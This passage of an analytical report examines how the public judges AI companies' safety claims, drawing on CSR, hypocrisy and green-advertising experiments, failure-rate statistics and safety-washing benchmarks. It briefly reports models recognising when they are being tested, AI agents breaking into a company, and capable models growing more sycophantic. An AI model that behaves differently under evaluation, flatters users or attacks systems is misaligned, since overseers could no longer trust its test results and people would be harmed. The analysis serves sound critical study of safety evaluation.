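|---|---|---|
| Nothing about good deeds | 3.27 | 3.24 |
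| Related cause, company's advertising | 2.31 | 2.03 |
| Related cause, independent source | 3.45 | 3.12 |
| Unrelated cause, company's advertising | 3.46 | 3.61 |
| Unrelated cause, independent source | 4.38 | 5.13 |

A company's rating fell by about a point when it advertised its support for a cause that its business harms. The rating rose only when an independent source reported that the company supported an unrelated cause. There was no statistically significant difference when the company advertised its support for an unrelated cause, or when an independent source reported its support for a cause that its business harms.

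The students found the information about equally believable whoever it came from. They accepted that Zenet had given money to cancer charities, but thought less of the company for advertising the donations. Similarly, readers may believe every number in an AI company's system card and still distrust the company.

The students took it for granted that companies wanted a better image, and did not punish them simply for that. They rated this motive at about 6.6 out of 7 on average in both experiments, with no significant differences between the groups. The groups differed in how much they thought the company also cared about the cause. In the statistical analysis, this perceived sincerity accounted for a little over a third of the effect of the source in the tobacco experiment and about half of it in the oil experiment. But the students rated the company before its motives, so some may have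 judged its motives harshly because they had just given it a bad rating.

The third experiment, with 139 students, tested whether ratings of a company depended on how much it gave to charity compared with how much it spent advertising the gift. All the students except those in the control groups learned from a company's advertising that it supported cancer charities. In one version, the company gave $18.3 million and spent $2.1 million on advertising the gift, and in another the two amounts were reversed. The tobacco company's rating rose from 3.27 to 4.17 when it gave more than it spent on advertising, and fell to 1.63 when it gave less. The rating of an invented maker of nicotine patches, which had a good reputation, rose from 5.65 to 6.30 in the first case and fell to 4.21 in the second. Both companies were therefore rated lower when they gave $2.1 million and spent far more to advertise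 it than when they gave nothing.

This is the most encouraging result for a distrusted company, because a generous gift overcame a bad reputation, a related cause and a self-interested source all at once. However, the company that spent more on its gift than on advertising it also gave almost nine times as much money, so people may have responded to the size of the gift rather than the ratio of giving to advertising. Yoon and colleagues also acknowledge that they deliberately made the differences between conditions stark. For example, the students who read about Exxon first learned that it was considered the worst company in its industry on environmental responsibility. The first two experiments also had only about 25 students per group, so the size of each effect is uncertain.

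### Message, channel and audience

In *Maximizing Business Returns to Corporate Social Responsibility*, Du, Bhattacharya and Sen (2010) combine research of this kind and argue that a company's message works better if it shows how much the company has committed, what the effort has achieved and why the company is making it. People tend to trust newspapers and customers more than the company's own advertisements, because the company has less control over what they say. Investors and campaigners look for detailed information, but most of the public does not. People who already care about an issue pay more attention to what a company says about it.

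Much of this fits the experiments, but Du and her colleagues generally favour causes that fit the company's business, reasoning that a mismatch puzzles people, who then look for hidden motives. Yoon and colleagues found the opposite for companies whose business damages the cause. Fit can mean that a company has relevant expertise or that it contributes to the problem, and separating the two makes these views easier to reconcile. A food company that stocks a food bank is using its expertise, while a tobacco company that funds cancer research reminds people of the cancers it causes. An AI company's safety work fits in both ways, since the company knows its models best and also creates the danger.

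The account also suggests that one announcement will rarely suit every audience. A system card hundreds of pages long can satisfy an evaluator who wants to know how a test worked, but most of the public will only read a sentence about it in a news story. Their impression of it therefore depends partly on journalists, over whom the company has little control.

### Are the companies that most need trust the least believed?

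*The Double-Edge of Organizational Legitimation* (Ashforth and Gibbs, 1990) gives a theoretical reason why companies may be least believed when they most need to be. An organisation has legitimacy when people accept its aims and methods as proper. If its legitimacy is secure, routine gestures are enough to maintain it, but an organisation that is new to a field or under attack has to work much harder to justify itself. The people it needs to persuade already doubt it, so they examine its claims more closely and may see the effort itself as manipulation. If the organisation responds by making its claims more forcefully, it can confirm their suspicion.

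The tobacco company lost support by advertising its gifts to cancer charities, which fits this argument well. But it gained support when its gift was large and its advertising budget was small. Yoon and colleagues conclude that their results contradict the simpler idea that good deeds are futile for companies with little credibility.

Ulke and Schons (2016), in *CSR as a Selling of Indulgences*, found what looks like the reverse of the pattern Ashforth and Gibbs describe. Their experiment had 1,717 participants and covered 71 real companies in various industries. Information about a company's CSR, which only some participants received, made companies with bad reputations more credible but had no positive effect for companies with good ones.

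The two positions conflict less than they seem to. Ashforth and Gibbs were concerned with how much people believe a distrusted company, whereas Ulke and Schons measured how much good news improved people's opinion of one. People can come to think better of a distrusted company and still believe it less than its rivals. Similarly, in Lyon and Maxwell's model of disclosure, a success improves a firm's image most when everyone expected the firm to do badly.

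The choice of cause probably explains part of the difference as well. Lee, Chang and colleagues (2016), in *A Study on the Interaction between Corporate Reputation and Negativity Framing*, found that companies with poor reputations can improve people's view of their CSR by choosing causes less connected with their business, which agrees with the results for Zenet and Exxon. So the evidence supports a narrower version of the legitimacy argument, in which a distrusted company is likely to lose support when it praises itself on the subject that made people distrust it, but can gain support in other ways.

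### When conduct contradicts the statement

Perceived hypocrisy is the audience's belief that a company claims to be something it is not. *Corporate Hypocrisy* (Wagner, Lutz and Weitz, 2009) made it a standard subject of marketing research. In the first of the paper's three experiments, participants read a company's statement of its social policy and learned about conduct that conflicted with it. They saw the company as more hypocritical if the statement came before the conduct than if it came after. Making the statement could even backfire, because people who saw hypocrisy thought the company less socially responsible and then liked it less.

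One plausible reason is that people see bad conduct after a statement as a broken promise, but can see a statement made after bad conduct as an attempt to improve. Anthropic published a promise to pause dangerous development and later dropped it, which fits the first pattern. Statements about better security after the attack on Hugging Face are closer to the second. But the leading AI companies had already published safety policies by then, so they could not present these statements as a first commitment made in response to a problem.

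In the second experiment, the researchers varied how abstract the policy statement was. Abstract wording reduced the risk of speaking first, presumably because a general aspiration is harder to contradict than a specific promise. A company that uses abstract wording may therefore look more honest while giving the public less information to check whether it has kept its word. Experiments on specific and numerical claims instead measure whether people believe the claim before any conflicting conduct comes to light.

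A third experiment tested inoculation, in which a company exposes people to a mild form of the criticism it may later face. This reduced perceived hypocrisy whether the company's statement came before or after its conduct. An AI company publishing a safety policy might, for example, say that it expects to revise the policy and that critics will call some revisions retreats.

Later experiments have repeated the central finding with other companies. Lewin and Warren (2024), in *Hypocrites! Social Media Reactions and Stakeholder Backlash to Conflicting CSR Information*, report six studies. In one, 300 people in the US read part of a sustainability report by the machinery maker Caterpillar. Half also read a news article about the company's spending on lobbying, which was mainly meant to block action on climate change. Those who read the article rated Caterpillar's hypocrisy at 5.27 on average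 on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.03 for the others.

That large difference could partly be a reaction to bad news of any kind, because the comparison group read no critical article. Another study, by Lewin and Warren, addressed this by varying whether an invented company and *Forbes* magazine each gave good or bad reports about the company. People who received conflicting reports rated the company's hypocrisy at 4.34, compared with 3.81 for everyone else. This difference is much smaller and only just statistically significant (p = 0.04). Lewin and Warren also write that conflicting reports made people 43 times more likely to accuse the company of hypocrisy on social media. The coefficient they give corresponds to odds only about seven times as high, so the larger figure is probably a mistake.

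People may prefer consistent bad news to conflicting reports. In one study, 338 people at a US university compared two situations. In the first, a company reported progress while a news organisation reported decline. In the second, both reported decline. On average, participants preferred the second, and many explained that the company was at least honest. Among those who preferred the conflicting reports, about half said some sign of improvement was better than none.

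In *Calls to Action*, Lewin and Warren (2024) found that participants punished companies for poor social performance whether they learned of it from the company's own report or from the news. They were less interested in investing in the company, working for it or buying from it, and more likely to post negative comments.

*Hypocrites!* also separates two ways of failing to live up to a claim. A company may work against its stated aim, for example by lobbying against climate laws, or simply fail to make progress. In the last study, with 450 adults, most of them living in the UK, both kinds of failure made a company seem more hypocritical, with no significant difference between them. If that holds for AI, a company that misses a safety target it honestly tried to meet may face much the same accusation as one that campaigns against safety rules.

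That study also tested whether a good reputation protects a company. Participants read about either Clorox, a cleaning products company with an excellent reputation, or Monsanto, an agricultural company with a very poor one. News that the company had made no progress towards its social goals raised perceived hypocrisy by 1.3 points for Clorox and 0.6 for Monsanto. News of its lobbying raised it by about 1.3 points for Clorox and 0.5 for Monsanto. The study concludes that credibility makes a company more vulnerable.

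This finding may worry Anthropic, which has built much of its reputation on safety. But it is based on only two companies, which differ in many ways besides credibility. People may also have considered Monsanto hypocritical from the start, leaving less room for their opinion to get worse. Even if a trusted company's reputation falls further, it may not end up worse than a distrusted company's.

Most of these studies measure what people say they would do. *Corporate Social Hypocrisy and Firm Sales* (2019) combines two experiments with ten years of sales data from 3,308 firms, and concludes that consumers buy less from firms that falsely claim to be socially responsible. Sales data are better evidence than stated intentions that hypocrisy costs companies money, but struggling firms may both exaggerate their good deeds and lose customers for other reasons.

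### What carries over to AI safety?

Buyers often cannot tell whether an AI product is safe, even after using it. A bank may use a model for a year without trouble and still not know whether it would resist a skilled attacker. *Trust in AI* (Afroogh, Akbari and colleagues, 2024), a review of 329 papers, describes how the opaque workings of AI systems make them hard for ordinary users to understand. Shoppers usually cannot check a company's donations either, but the charity knows whether the money arrived. With AI safety, even an expert with access to the model may be unsure, because some models can detect when they are being tested.

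When people cannot judge a claim directly, they have to rely more on what they think of the speaker. This strengthens the case for applying the findings on motives and sources to AI. But the difficulty of judging claims also limits how much an independent source can help. The nonprofit in the tobacco experiment only had to report that Zenet gave money to charities. METR can similarly report that its staff have access to Anthropic's internal systems, but it cannot certify that a model will never do serious harm. A neutral source should therefore help more with narrow facts than with broad assurances of safety.

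The findings on hypocrisy apply less well to AI companies, because people in the experiments learned about the conflicting conduct within minutes. When it is uncertain what is safe, an AI company's failure may stay hidden for years, or come to light only because the company discloses it, and people who never hear about the failure cannot accuse the company of hypocrisy.

An AI company that announces safety work resembles a tobacco company that supports cancer charities, because the harm comes from its own product. This strengthens the warning about self-praise. The company cannot avoid the problem by choosing another cause, as Lee and colleagues suggest, because supporting forests would not show whether its models are safe. Its self-interest is also obvious, since safe models are easier to sell and alarming ones attract attention. Given Forehand and Grier's results, such a company should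 avoid claiming to act only for the public.

The tobacco results are a better guide to how people will judge an AI company's grants and advertising than to how they will judge a delayed release. Zenet's donations did nothing to make its cigarettes less harmful, and Yoon and colleagues suggest that people doubt such gifts because a company that really cared about cancer would change its business. A grant to outside safety researchers from a company that carries on as before is similar to Zenet's donation. Some safety measures do change the business, however, as when OpenAI changed what it sold by shelving GPT-6.1 Astra.

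Another difference is that much of the possible harm falls on people who are not customers. If agents attack hospitals or power companies, the victims may never have paid for an AI product. This makes results on buying intentions less useful, because non-customers can't respond by buying less. Lewin and Warren's measures of moral outrage and social media posts are more relevant, because non-customers can still complain in public and vote for stricter laws.

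It also weakens the finding that people accept strategic motives. A customer may not mind that a company wants to attract buyers with a better product, since the customer gets the product. Someone who bears part of the risk and gets nothing in return has less reason to accept that motive. Admitting a business motive may therefore help less with the public than with customers. The CSR experiments described here don't test this, because they compare companies and messages. They don't compare people who benefit from a product with people who only bear its risks.

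Finally, experts disagree about what counts as safe. In the CSR experiments, the conflict was easy to see because a company reported progress and *Forbes* reported decline. But informed people may judge the same AI company by different standards. Anthropic can meet Amodei's standard, which allows training to continue, and still look hypocritical to someone who shares Jacob Coxon's stricter view.

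Such disagreement makes it easier for a company to explain its conduct, so a single piece of conflicting evidence may have less effect than it had in the experiments. It may also mean that some expert is always ready to contradict the company, which would make accusations of hypocrisy more common. The CSR research doesn't show which effect is larger. The disagreement more clearly weakens the advantage of independent sources. A newspaper could report Exxon's donations without having to decide what a donation is, but an evaluator has to choose which dangers to test for and how much risk is acceptable, and critics can dispute those choices.

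### Experiments with AI products

Acar, Wiertz and Ghosh ran the closest test involving AI, a study of 3,268 consumers published in *Harvard Business Review*. *How responsible AI protects the bottom line* (2025), a summary by the department store association IADS, lists five features of AI products that they examined: privacy, auditability, autonomy, personalisation and understandability. Privacy had an average importance score of 31 per cent and auditability 26 per cent. Privacy remained important after the researchers accounted for price and performance. For some applications, responsible features raised adoption from 2.4 to 63.19 per cent.

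The summary does not state whether participants chose between products or only rated their intentions. Importance scores usually come from a conjoint experiment, in which people repeatedly choose between hypothetical products that differ in several features. The researcher then estimates how much each feature affects the choices:

importance of a feature = effect of moving it from its worst to its best version / sum of these effects for all features

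Acar, Wiertz and Ghosh probably used this method. If so, they measured hypothetical choices, which are somewhat more informative than ratings of intentions because people have to give up one feature to get another. But nobody has to spend money or use the product.

A conjoint score also depends on which versions of a feature the researcher offers. Privacy will look very important if the worst option is that the company sells everyone's data, and less important if the worst option is a slightly longer storage period. The 61-percentage-point rise in adoption likewise depends on the versions compared. It shows that the features can matter a great deal in some comparisons, but real products rarely differ as much as the best and worst designs in an experiment.

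The high score for auditability suggests that people value being able to have a system checked, which fits the CSR finding that independent sources help. But experiments of this type usually present a product's features as facts, so participants decide whether they want privacy without having to decide whether to believe a company that promises it. A high score therefore shows demand for the feature but is weak evidence of how people would respond to a safety announcement. Most of the features also protect or please the customer, so we can't infer much from the scores about how people view dangers to others.

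Querci (2022) found in *Explaining how algorithms work reduces consumers' concerns* that detailed explanations of how an AI algorithm works made consumers feel they understood it better and reduced their concern about data collection. The lower concern made them more inclined to adopt the technology. The experiments measured how well people felt they understood the algorithm, and that feeling may grow without making them better at telling a safe system from a dangerous one. An AI company might therefore be able to reassure customers by clearly explaining how its safeguards work, even if the safeguards are weak.

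## Do numbers make a safety claim more credible than general assurances?

AI companies often call their testing "rigorous" or "extensive", and sometimes give figures instead. A figure may let readers check the claim, or may only make it sound more convincing. Most experiments on this come from advertising research and concern claims about recyclable batteries or low-energy factories. They suggest that people usually believe a specific claim somewhat more than a vague one, even when they can check neither.

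### Turning "rigorously tested" into a claim someone can check

Suppose a company announces that it has rigorously tested whether its chatbot refuses to help with cyberattacks. The testing could have taken two hours or two months, and the results could have been excellent or terrible. The table adds detail to the announcement one step at a time, using invented figures.

| What the company adds | Example | What a reader can now do |
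|---|---|---|
| Nothing | "We rigorously tested the model" | Very little |
| A rate | The model gave help 1% of the time | Object if a later test finds a much higher rate |
| The number of trials | It gave help in 3 of 300 attempts | Judge how much luck could have affected the rate |
| The test conditions | Outside specialists had two hours for each attempt, and the model had the same safeguards as the public version | Judge whether the test resembles real misuse, and repeat it |
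| An uncertainty range | The true rate is probably between 0.2% and 2.9% (95% confidence interval) | See how bad the true rate could plausibly be |
| A comparison | The previous model gave help in 12 of 300 attempts under the same conditions | Judge whether the new model is an improvement |

A rate can be nearly useless without details of what was measured and how. Ganz and Grimes (2018), in *How claim specificity can improve claim credibility in green advertising*, discuss a claim from an older experiment that a razor gave "twice as many close shaves as its nearest competitor". They consider it vague despite the number, because it doesn't define a close shave, give the number of shaves or name the competitor. AI companies have a similar problem defining what counts as a failure. If a model declines to write an attack program but explains how to write one, the company may count the response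 as a refusal, while a critic would count it as a failure.

The test conditions probably matter most. The number of trials and the uncertainty range account only for chance, and the range of 0.2 to 2.9 per cent assumes that real attackers behave like the testers. If attackers are more skilled or patient than the testers, the model may fail far more often in use.

The comparison is informative because the new model failed 3 times and the previous one 12, a larger gap than chance would usually produce. If the previous model had failed only 5 times, nobody could tell from this test whether the new one was better.

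### No failures in 300 trials

People can easily read too much into a perfect score. If a model's true failure rate is p, and the outcome of one trial doesn't affect the others, then over n trials:

chance of no failures = (1 − p)ⁿ

A model that fails in 1 per cent of attempts has about a 4.9 per cent chance of passing all 300 trials (0.99³⁰⁰). At the usual 95 per cent confidence level, 300 trials without a failure therefore rule out true failure rates above about 1 per cent, but not lower ones.

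If a test finds no failures, the highest plausible failure rate is about 3 divided by the number of trials. To rule out a rate above one in 10,000, a company would need about 30,000 trials with no failures.

Whether a 1 per cent failure rate is tolerable depends on how people use the model. If they made a million harmful requests a day, the model would fail 10,000 times a day. Attackers can also try again, and someone who makes 100 independent attempts has a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once.

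The calculation understates the possible failure rate when the trials resemble each other. Suppose the 300 trials consist of 10 requests, each reworded 30 times, and the rewording doesn't change how the model responds. The company has then effectively run 10 trials, and the true failure rate could be as high as 26 per cent.

### Do people believe specific claims more?

Ganz and Grimes tested whether specific claims are more credible than vague ones, using short environmental claims about six products and 274 British adults. One group read specific claims, such as that a battery was free from toxic heavy metals and 98 per cent recyclable. The other read vague claims of similar length about the same features. Participants rated each claim on nine scales, such as dishonest to honest, and the researchers averaged the ratings into a credibility score from 1 to 7.

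The specific claims scored 4.86 on average and the vague ones 4.28, a moderate difference of about 0.6 standard deviations. Specific claims scored higher for every product, although the difference for toothpaste was small enough that it could be due to chance.

Specific claims had about the same advantage over vague ones for products that people associated with environmental damage, such as refrigerators, as for products like towels. But people doubted both kinds of claim more when the product seemed harmful. A specific claim about a harmful product scored 4.65, barely above the 4.52 for a vague claim about a less harmful one. If AI is similar, figures will help a company whose product frightens people, but they may do little more than offset that fear.

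Participants found the specific claims more credible without being able to check them. Ganz and Grimes had written the claims themselves and deliberately used details that shoppers would find very hard to verify, such as how much energy a factory used. Participants may have reasoned that a company would not risk inventing a precise figure, which is sensible when someone else is likely to check it. A false failure rate in a system card could gain credibility in the same way until somebody exposed it.

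Other experiments found a similar advantage for details that aren't numbers. *The role of message specificity in corporate social responsibility communication* (Robinson and Eilert, 2018) compared companies that named the charities they supported with companies that mentioned only a general issue, such as health. People trusted a company more, and rated it more highly, when it named the charities. This held when a company gave to a single issue, but the advantage was limited when it gave to several.

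Specific wording may also affect the motives people attribute to an organisation. Shin and Ki, in *Attribution and attributional processes of organizations' environmental messages*, found that specific messages made people more inclined to credit an organisation with intrinsic motives, such as real concern for the environment, while vague messages made them suspect extrinsic motives, such as improving its image. These impressions affected how credible people found the message and the organisation.

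None of these experiments isolates the effect of a number. The battery claim gave a percentage but also mentioned toxic metals, and Robinson and Eilert's specific messages contained names. The evidence therefore suggests that concrete detail in general makes a claim more credible. An AI company might gain as much credibility by naming the organisation that tested its model as by publishing the result.

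### Why the results sometimes conflict

Janssen, Swaen and Du (2022) found in two experiments, reported in *Is a specific claim always better?*, that the benefit of specific environmental claims depended on how competent and how warm (roughly, well-intentioned) people thought the brand was. In some cases, a specific claim backfired. If this carries over to AI, publishing the same failure rate could help one company and harm another.

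People also seem slow to suspect vague claims. In experiments with 486 people in the United States and 300 in Germany, false environmental claims made participants suspect greenwashing, but vague ones didn't, however much participants knew or cared about the environment.

People can find a claim less convincing without suspecting deception, so this can be consistent with Ganz and Grimes's results. Even the vague claims in the British experiment scored slightly above the middle of the credibility scale. An AI company that says only that it tests its models rigorously may therefore lose some credibility, but most of its audience probably won't accuse it of hiding something, though people who read safety documents for a living are more likely to.

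### What happens when a critic replies?

Critics often contradict a company's claims. *They Did Not Walk the Green Talk!* (Orazi and Chan, 2018) reports two experiments that included such contradictions. In the second, 210 Americans read about an invented paper company that claimed either to be environmentally friendly or, more specifically, to use certified suppliers, 100 per cent recycled paper, efficient machinery and non-toxic chemicals.

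The participants then imagined hearing a news report that contradicted the company. One version said only that the company was not environmentally friendly, while the other cited its non-recycled paper, inefficient machinery and toxic chemicals. The table shows how credible the participants found the company afterwards, on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Company's claim | After vague criticism | After specific criticism |
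|---|---|---|
| Vague | 2.03 | 1.82 |
| Specific | 3.04 | 1.97 |

After vague criticism, people rated the company about a point more credible if it had made a specific claim rather than a vague one. Specific criticism removed almost all of that advantage, but the company was still no worse off than if its claim had been vague. When the company's claim was vague, the kind of criticism made no significant difference. The first experiment, with 160 people and a furniture company, produced much the same pattern for people's opinion of the brand and their interest in buying from it.

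Wagner, Lutz and Weitz had found that abstract wording made a company seem less hypocritical when its conduct contradicted its policy. Orazi and Chan give less reason to recommend vagueness. In their first experiment, after specific criticism, participants liked the company with the vague claim slightly more than the one with the specific claim (2.23 compared with 1.86), but with about 40 people in each group, that difference could easily be due to chance.

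Everyone in these experiments heard some criticism, so the experiments don't show how much it reduced the company's credibility. The paper company's specific claim also mentioned certification, so the suggestion of outside verification, rather than the claim's specificity, may have protected it.

Still, the pattern makes sense for AI. If a company reports that its model failed in 3 of 300 attempts, a critic can address that evidence by repeating the test and finding 60 failures, but not by just calling the model unsafe. Publishing a figure therefore gives more influence to critics who can run their own tests, which is good for the public but risky for a company with a weak result.

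### Does admitting uncertainty make a claim less believable?

A company may leave out the uncertainty range for fear of sounding unsure. Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026) tested a related question in *Generics in science communication*, using 18 findings from psychology and medicine. Each finding appeared as a sweeping statement in the present tense ("statins reduce the risk"), in the past tense, or with a hedge such as "might" or "the study suggests". The researchers analysed ratings from 432 people together with 100 responses from two AI chatbots.

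On a five-point scale, readers rated hedged findings 0.14 points less credible than sweeping ones, and findings in the past tense 0.05 points more credible. Both differences are small. The past tense also made readers less likely to assume that a finding applied to everyone. So an AI company probably loses no credibility by writing that its model "refused 297 of 300 harmful requests in a March test" instead of "refuses harmful requests", and the first version makes it clearer that the result comes from one test.

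The participants also chose the best wording for a finding and explained why. Of the people who took part, 64 per cent preferred "this study suggests" and only 6 per cent preferred the sweeping version. Many disliked "might" because it told them almost nothing. The hedges may therefore have scored badly because some were uninformative, not because readers punish honesty about uncertainty.

Peters and colleagues tested words such as "might", so their results don't settle how people respond when a company publishes a numerical range. Unlike "might", a range shows how large the uncertainty is. A company that says its failure rate is probably between 0.2 and 2.9 per cent admits doubt, but also indicates that a rate of 10 per cent is unlikely under the test conditions.

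### What makes people trust an AI company?

Prissé, Mussagulova and Ho (2025) recruited 600 people in Singapore in February 2024 for an experiment on companies that make AI, reported in *Transparency and Public Communication Foster Trust in AI Companies*. The participants graded short descriptions of unnamed companies. Each description covered five characteristics with three possible versions each, giving 243 possible combinations. Everyone graded 40 descriptions, and the researchers treated the first 13 as practice.

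As in a conjoint experiment, the researchers could estimate how much each characteristic added to a company's grade. The table shows the gain in grade from replacing the version of each characteristic that the researchers considered worst with the one they considered best.

| Characteristic | Best version | Gain in grade |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | Fully explains how its AI technology works | 1.82 |
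| Benevolence | Envisions benefits for society and uses customers' feedback | 1.52 |
| Standards | Follows international industry standards instead of its own | 0.62 |
| Reliability | Its technology works in standard and a variety of complex environments | 0.14 |
| Data quality | Trains on a limited amount of data designed for the task | 0.02 |

A company with the worst version of every feature received a grade of about 2.9. Full explanations alone would have raised this to about 4.7, while the highest reliability alone would have raised it to only 3.0. In a second part of the experiment, participants repeatedly chose which of two companies they trusted more. When one offered full explanations and the other offered the most reliable technology, they chose the one with explanations about 80 per cent of the time.

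Prissé and colleagues suggest that people cared little about performance because they assumed that the technology would work well enough for their needs. People might still care about a failure rate, because "reliability" in the experiment referred to the range of situations a product could handle. Someone who doesn't care whether a chatbot can handle unusual tasks may still care a great deal whether it gives dangerous medical advice once in 100 conversations or once in 10,000. The descriptions contained no numbers, so the experiment can't show whether quantified claims would have earned more trust.

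The transparency result also calls for caution, because participants read that a company explained its technology but never saw the explanation. Prissé and colleagues think people may value explanations they can't understand because they expect others to check the explanations. If so, publishing test results could help even if most of the public never reads them, as long as people believe competent outsiders will.

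Companies that gave only "selective explanations" still gained 0.87, nearly half as much as those that explained everything. A company could take this as encouragement to publish only its favorable results. The participants knew that the explanations were selective, but readers of a real safety report often can't tell what the company left out.

The researchers recruited participants through Telegram groups, and students were probably overrepresented. The experiment took place more than two years before the attack on Hugging Face. People who have since read about AI agents breaking into a company may be less willing to assume that the technology works as it should.

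More recent evidence suggests that people want something firmer than assurances. In April 2026, YouGov used an AI interviewer to ask more than 1,100 US adults what they would tell the leaders of the biggest AI companies. YouGov summarised the answers as a demand for AI that earns trust "through proof rather than hype". The participants had chosen to talk to an AI interviewer, so they don't represent the country. The summary also doesn't specify what kind of proof a company should offer. One respondent wanted strict regulation with no company involvement, so a failure rate published by the company itself would presumably not have satisfied her.

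An experiment could test this directly by randomly assigning people to read one of three versions of the same AI safety announcement. The first would say only that the system was "rigorously tested", the second would give a failure rate, and the third would add the number of trials and the test conditions. The experiment should also vary whether the results are good or bad. If good and bad figures raised trust equally, people would be responding to the presence of numbers rather than their meaning.

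### What Waymo's crash rates can and can't show

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, makes unusually concrete safety claims. It publishes its crashes per million miles next to estimates for human drivers in the same places, with separate figures for several outcomes, such as crashes that injure someone. Outsiders can compare its crash counts with the reports it must file with the US road safety regulator. Chatbot developers have no equally obvious measure, because a harmful answer is harder to define than a crash and often leaves no public record.

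Robotaxis are hard to compare with human drivers. Drivers often don't report minor crashes to the police, so analysts have to estimate how many are missing, and a high estimate makes the taxis look better. Cars also have fewer crashes per mile on motorways than on city streets, so an average for all human driving would be unfair to taxis that mostly stay in cities. Readers also have to decide which drivers the taxis should beat, because the human average includes people who are drunk or exhausted. A robotaxi could do better than that average and still be worse than a sober, attentive driver.

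Deaths are the hardest outcome to compare because they are rare. In the United States, roughly one person dies for every 80 million miles driven. By the same arithmetic as for the 300 trials, a driverless fleet would need to drive about 240 million miles without a death to show at 95 per cent confidence that its death rate was lower. Less serious crashes provide evidence much sooner, but a system that avoids small collisions won't necessarily avoid deadly ones to the same degree.

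### How accurate numbers mislead

A company can make a failure rate look smaller by dividing the number of failures by a larger total. If a model helps with 30 of 300 attempted cyberattacks, its failure rate is 10 per cent. If the company adds 100,000 ordinary requests from the same period, it can truthfully report that the model gave improper help in 0.03 per cent of conversations. The smaller figure is a reasonable measure of how often the model fails in everyday use, but a bank can learn almost nothing from it about how the model behaves under attack.

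The choice of which tests to publish can mislead even more. If a model fails 5 per cent of the time and a company tests it in 20 separate batches of 50 trials, there is about an 80 per cent chance that at least one batch will contain no failures. If the company publishes only that batch, its claim will be true but misleading. Announcing the tests in advance, or letting an outside evaluator see all the results, can guard against this.

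A test may also fail to represent normal use. Orazi and Chan mention the diesel cars that Volkswagen programmed to switch on their emissions controls only during laboratory tests, which made even accurate laboratory measurements a poor guide to the cars' emissions on the road. An AI model can cause a similar problem without anyone intending it. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, sometimes recognised that it was being tested. More trials of the same kind would narrow the uncertainty range but would not correct this error. Scores on some safety benchmarks also rise simply because models become generally more capable.

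Decimal places can make a company seem to know more than it does. If a model passes 299 of 300 trials, its success rate is 99.67 per cent, but the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 98.2 to 99.99 per cent. "About 99 per cent, in 300 trials" would be less impressive but more informative. When an executive puts a percentage on the chance of human extinction, the number is only a personal judgement, with no trials behind it.

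## What is safety-washing, and when is the charge justified?

Safety-washing means presenting a company or product as safer, or more committed to safety, than the facts support. A company can do this without making a false statement, for example by publishing only the batch of tests in which its model never failed. Critics apply the term to benchmark scores, reassuring prose and broken promises, and each charge requires different evidence.

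### From hotel towels to AI models

The American environmentalist Jay Westerveld coined "greenwashing" in 1986 to describe hotels that asked guests to reuse towels for the planet's sake while saving on laundry. In 2019 the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, who had helped draft the European Union's ethics guidelines for AI, accused the industry of "ethics washing", by which he meant encouraging ethical debate to delay binding law.

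*Safetywashing*, a 2022 post on the online forum LessWrong, proposed the equivalent word for AI safety. Its author expected more people to exaggerate how much their projects helped AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems act as people intend) as the field drew more money and attention. A commenter remembered often hearing the word in 2018 among people who worked on AI ethics, so the post probably helped spread the word rather than coining it.

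The post's main example is a two-acre butterfly preserve owned by the oil company Chevron, which reportedly spent little on the butterflies and many millions on television advertisements about them. Its AI example is a start-up that planned to train models to use every software interface in the world and called this the "safest path to general intelligence". The author guessed that the project did more harm than good, but admitted to knowing nothing about it beyond the company's website.

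The author also guessed that the hotel signs do a little good and that some of the people who put them up mean well. Similarly, an AI company might employ a sincere and useful safety team, advertise it heavily and give it no power to delay a release. Even if the team's research is excellent, the company would be safety-washing because the publicity exaggerates the team's influence.

The comparison with greenwashing is imperfect because experts disagree about what makes AI safe, whereas anyone with the right instruments can measure a factory's emissions. A researcher who considers human extinction from AI far-fetched may regard his work on bias in hiring software as safety work. Someone who calls this safety-washing is objecting to his priorities and has not shown that he misled anyone.

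### An accusation is not yet a fact

In *Greenwashing Revisited* (2017), Seele and Gatti argued that greenwashing requires both a misleading environmental message and an outsider who accuses the company of sending one. On their account, a misleading message that nobody has challenged is only potential greenwashing, and an accusation against an honest company is false greenwashing.

The number of accusations against a company is a poor guide to how honest it is. Suppose a famous AI company makes 5 misleading claims and critics catch 80 per cent of them, while an obscure company makes 20 and critics catch 10 per cent. The famous company faces four accusations and the obscure one faces two, although the obscure company made four times as many misleading claims. Anthropic and OpenAI attract far more scrutiny than most developers, so they would probably face more accusations even if they were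 no less honest. Whether a company is safety-washing depends on how its claims compare with the facts, regardless of who has complained.

### Relabelling general ability as safety

A model can score higher on a safety benchmark (a standard set of questions or tasks with a scoring rule) just because its developer trained it with more data and computing power. If the company then announces that it has made AI safer, it is relabelling a gain in general ability. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) measured how many safety benchmarks allow this relabelling.

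They started with the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of general ability, such as school mathematics and common-sense reasoning. From these they computed one ability score per model by principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of test scores on which the models differ most. That single number captured about 71 per cent of the variation in the models' results. They then ranked the models by ability, ranked them again on each safety benchmark, and compared the two rankings with Spearman's correlation. When no models tie, the formula is:

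ρ = 1 − 6 × Σd² / (n × (n² − 1))

Here n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. If two rankings of five models differ only by a swap of two neighbours, ρ is 1 − 12/120 = 0.9. A value near 0 means the rankings are unrelated, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other. The table gives some of the results, with every benchmark scored so that higher means safer.

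| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with general ability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | The model recognises everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | It avoids common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | It gives the kind of answers people prefer | 0.79 |
| BBQ, clear questions | It answers correctly when the text contains the answer | 0.77 |
| Human-written jailbreaks | It resists tricks meant to extract harmful help | −0.31 |
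| BBQ, ambiguous questions | It avoids stereotypes when the text leaves the answer open | −0.37 |
| Sycophancy | It doesn't just repeat the user's opinion | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biology | It lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

Tests of general ability correlate with each other at about 0.68 on average, so a safety benchmark whose correlation with general ability is near 0.8 ranks models much as another ability test would. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the benchmarks they examined were closely tied to general ability. The negative correlations matter just as much, because they mean that more capable models were more sycophantic and knew more about weapons. A company that reports only TruthfulQA and ETHICS scores can therefore show steady progress while some dangers grow.

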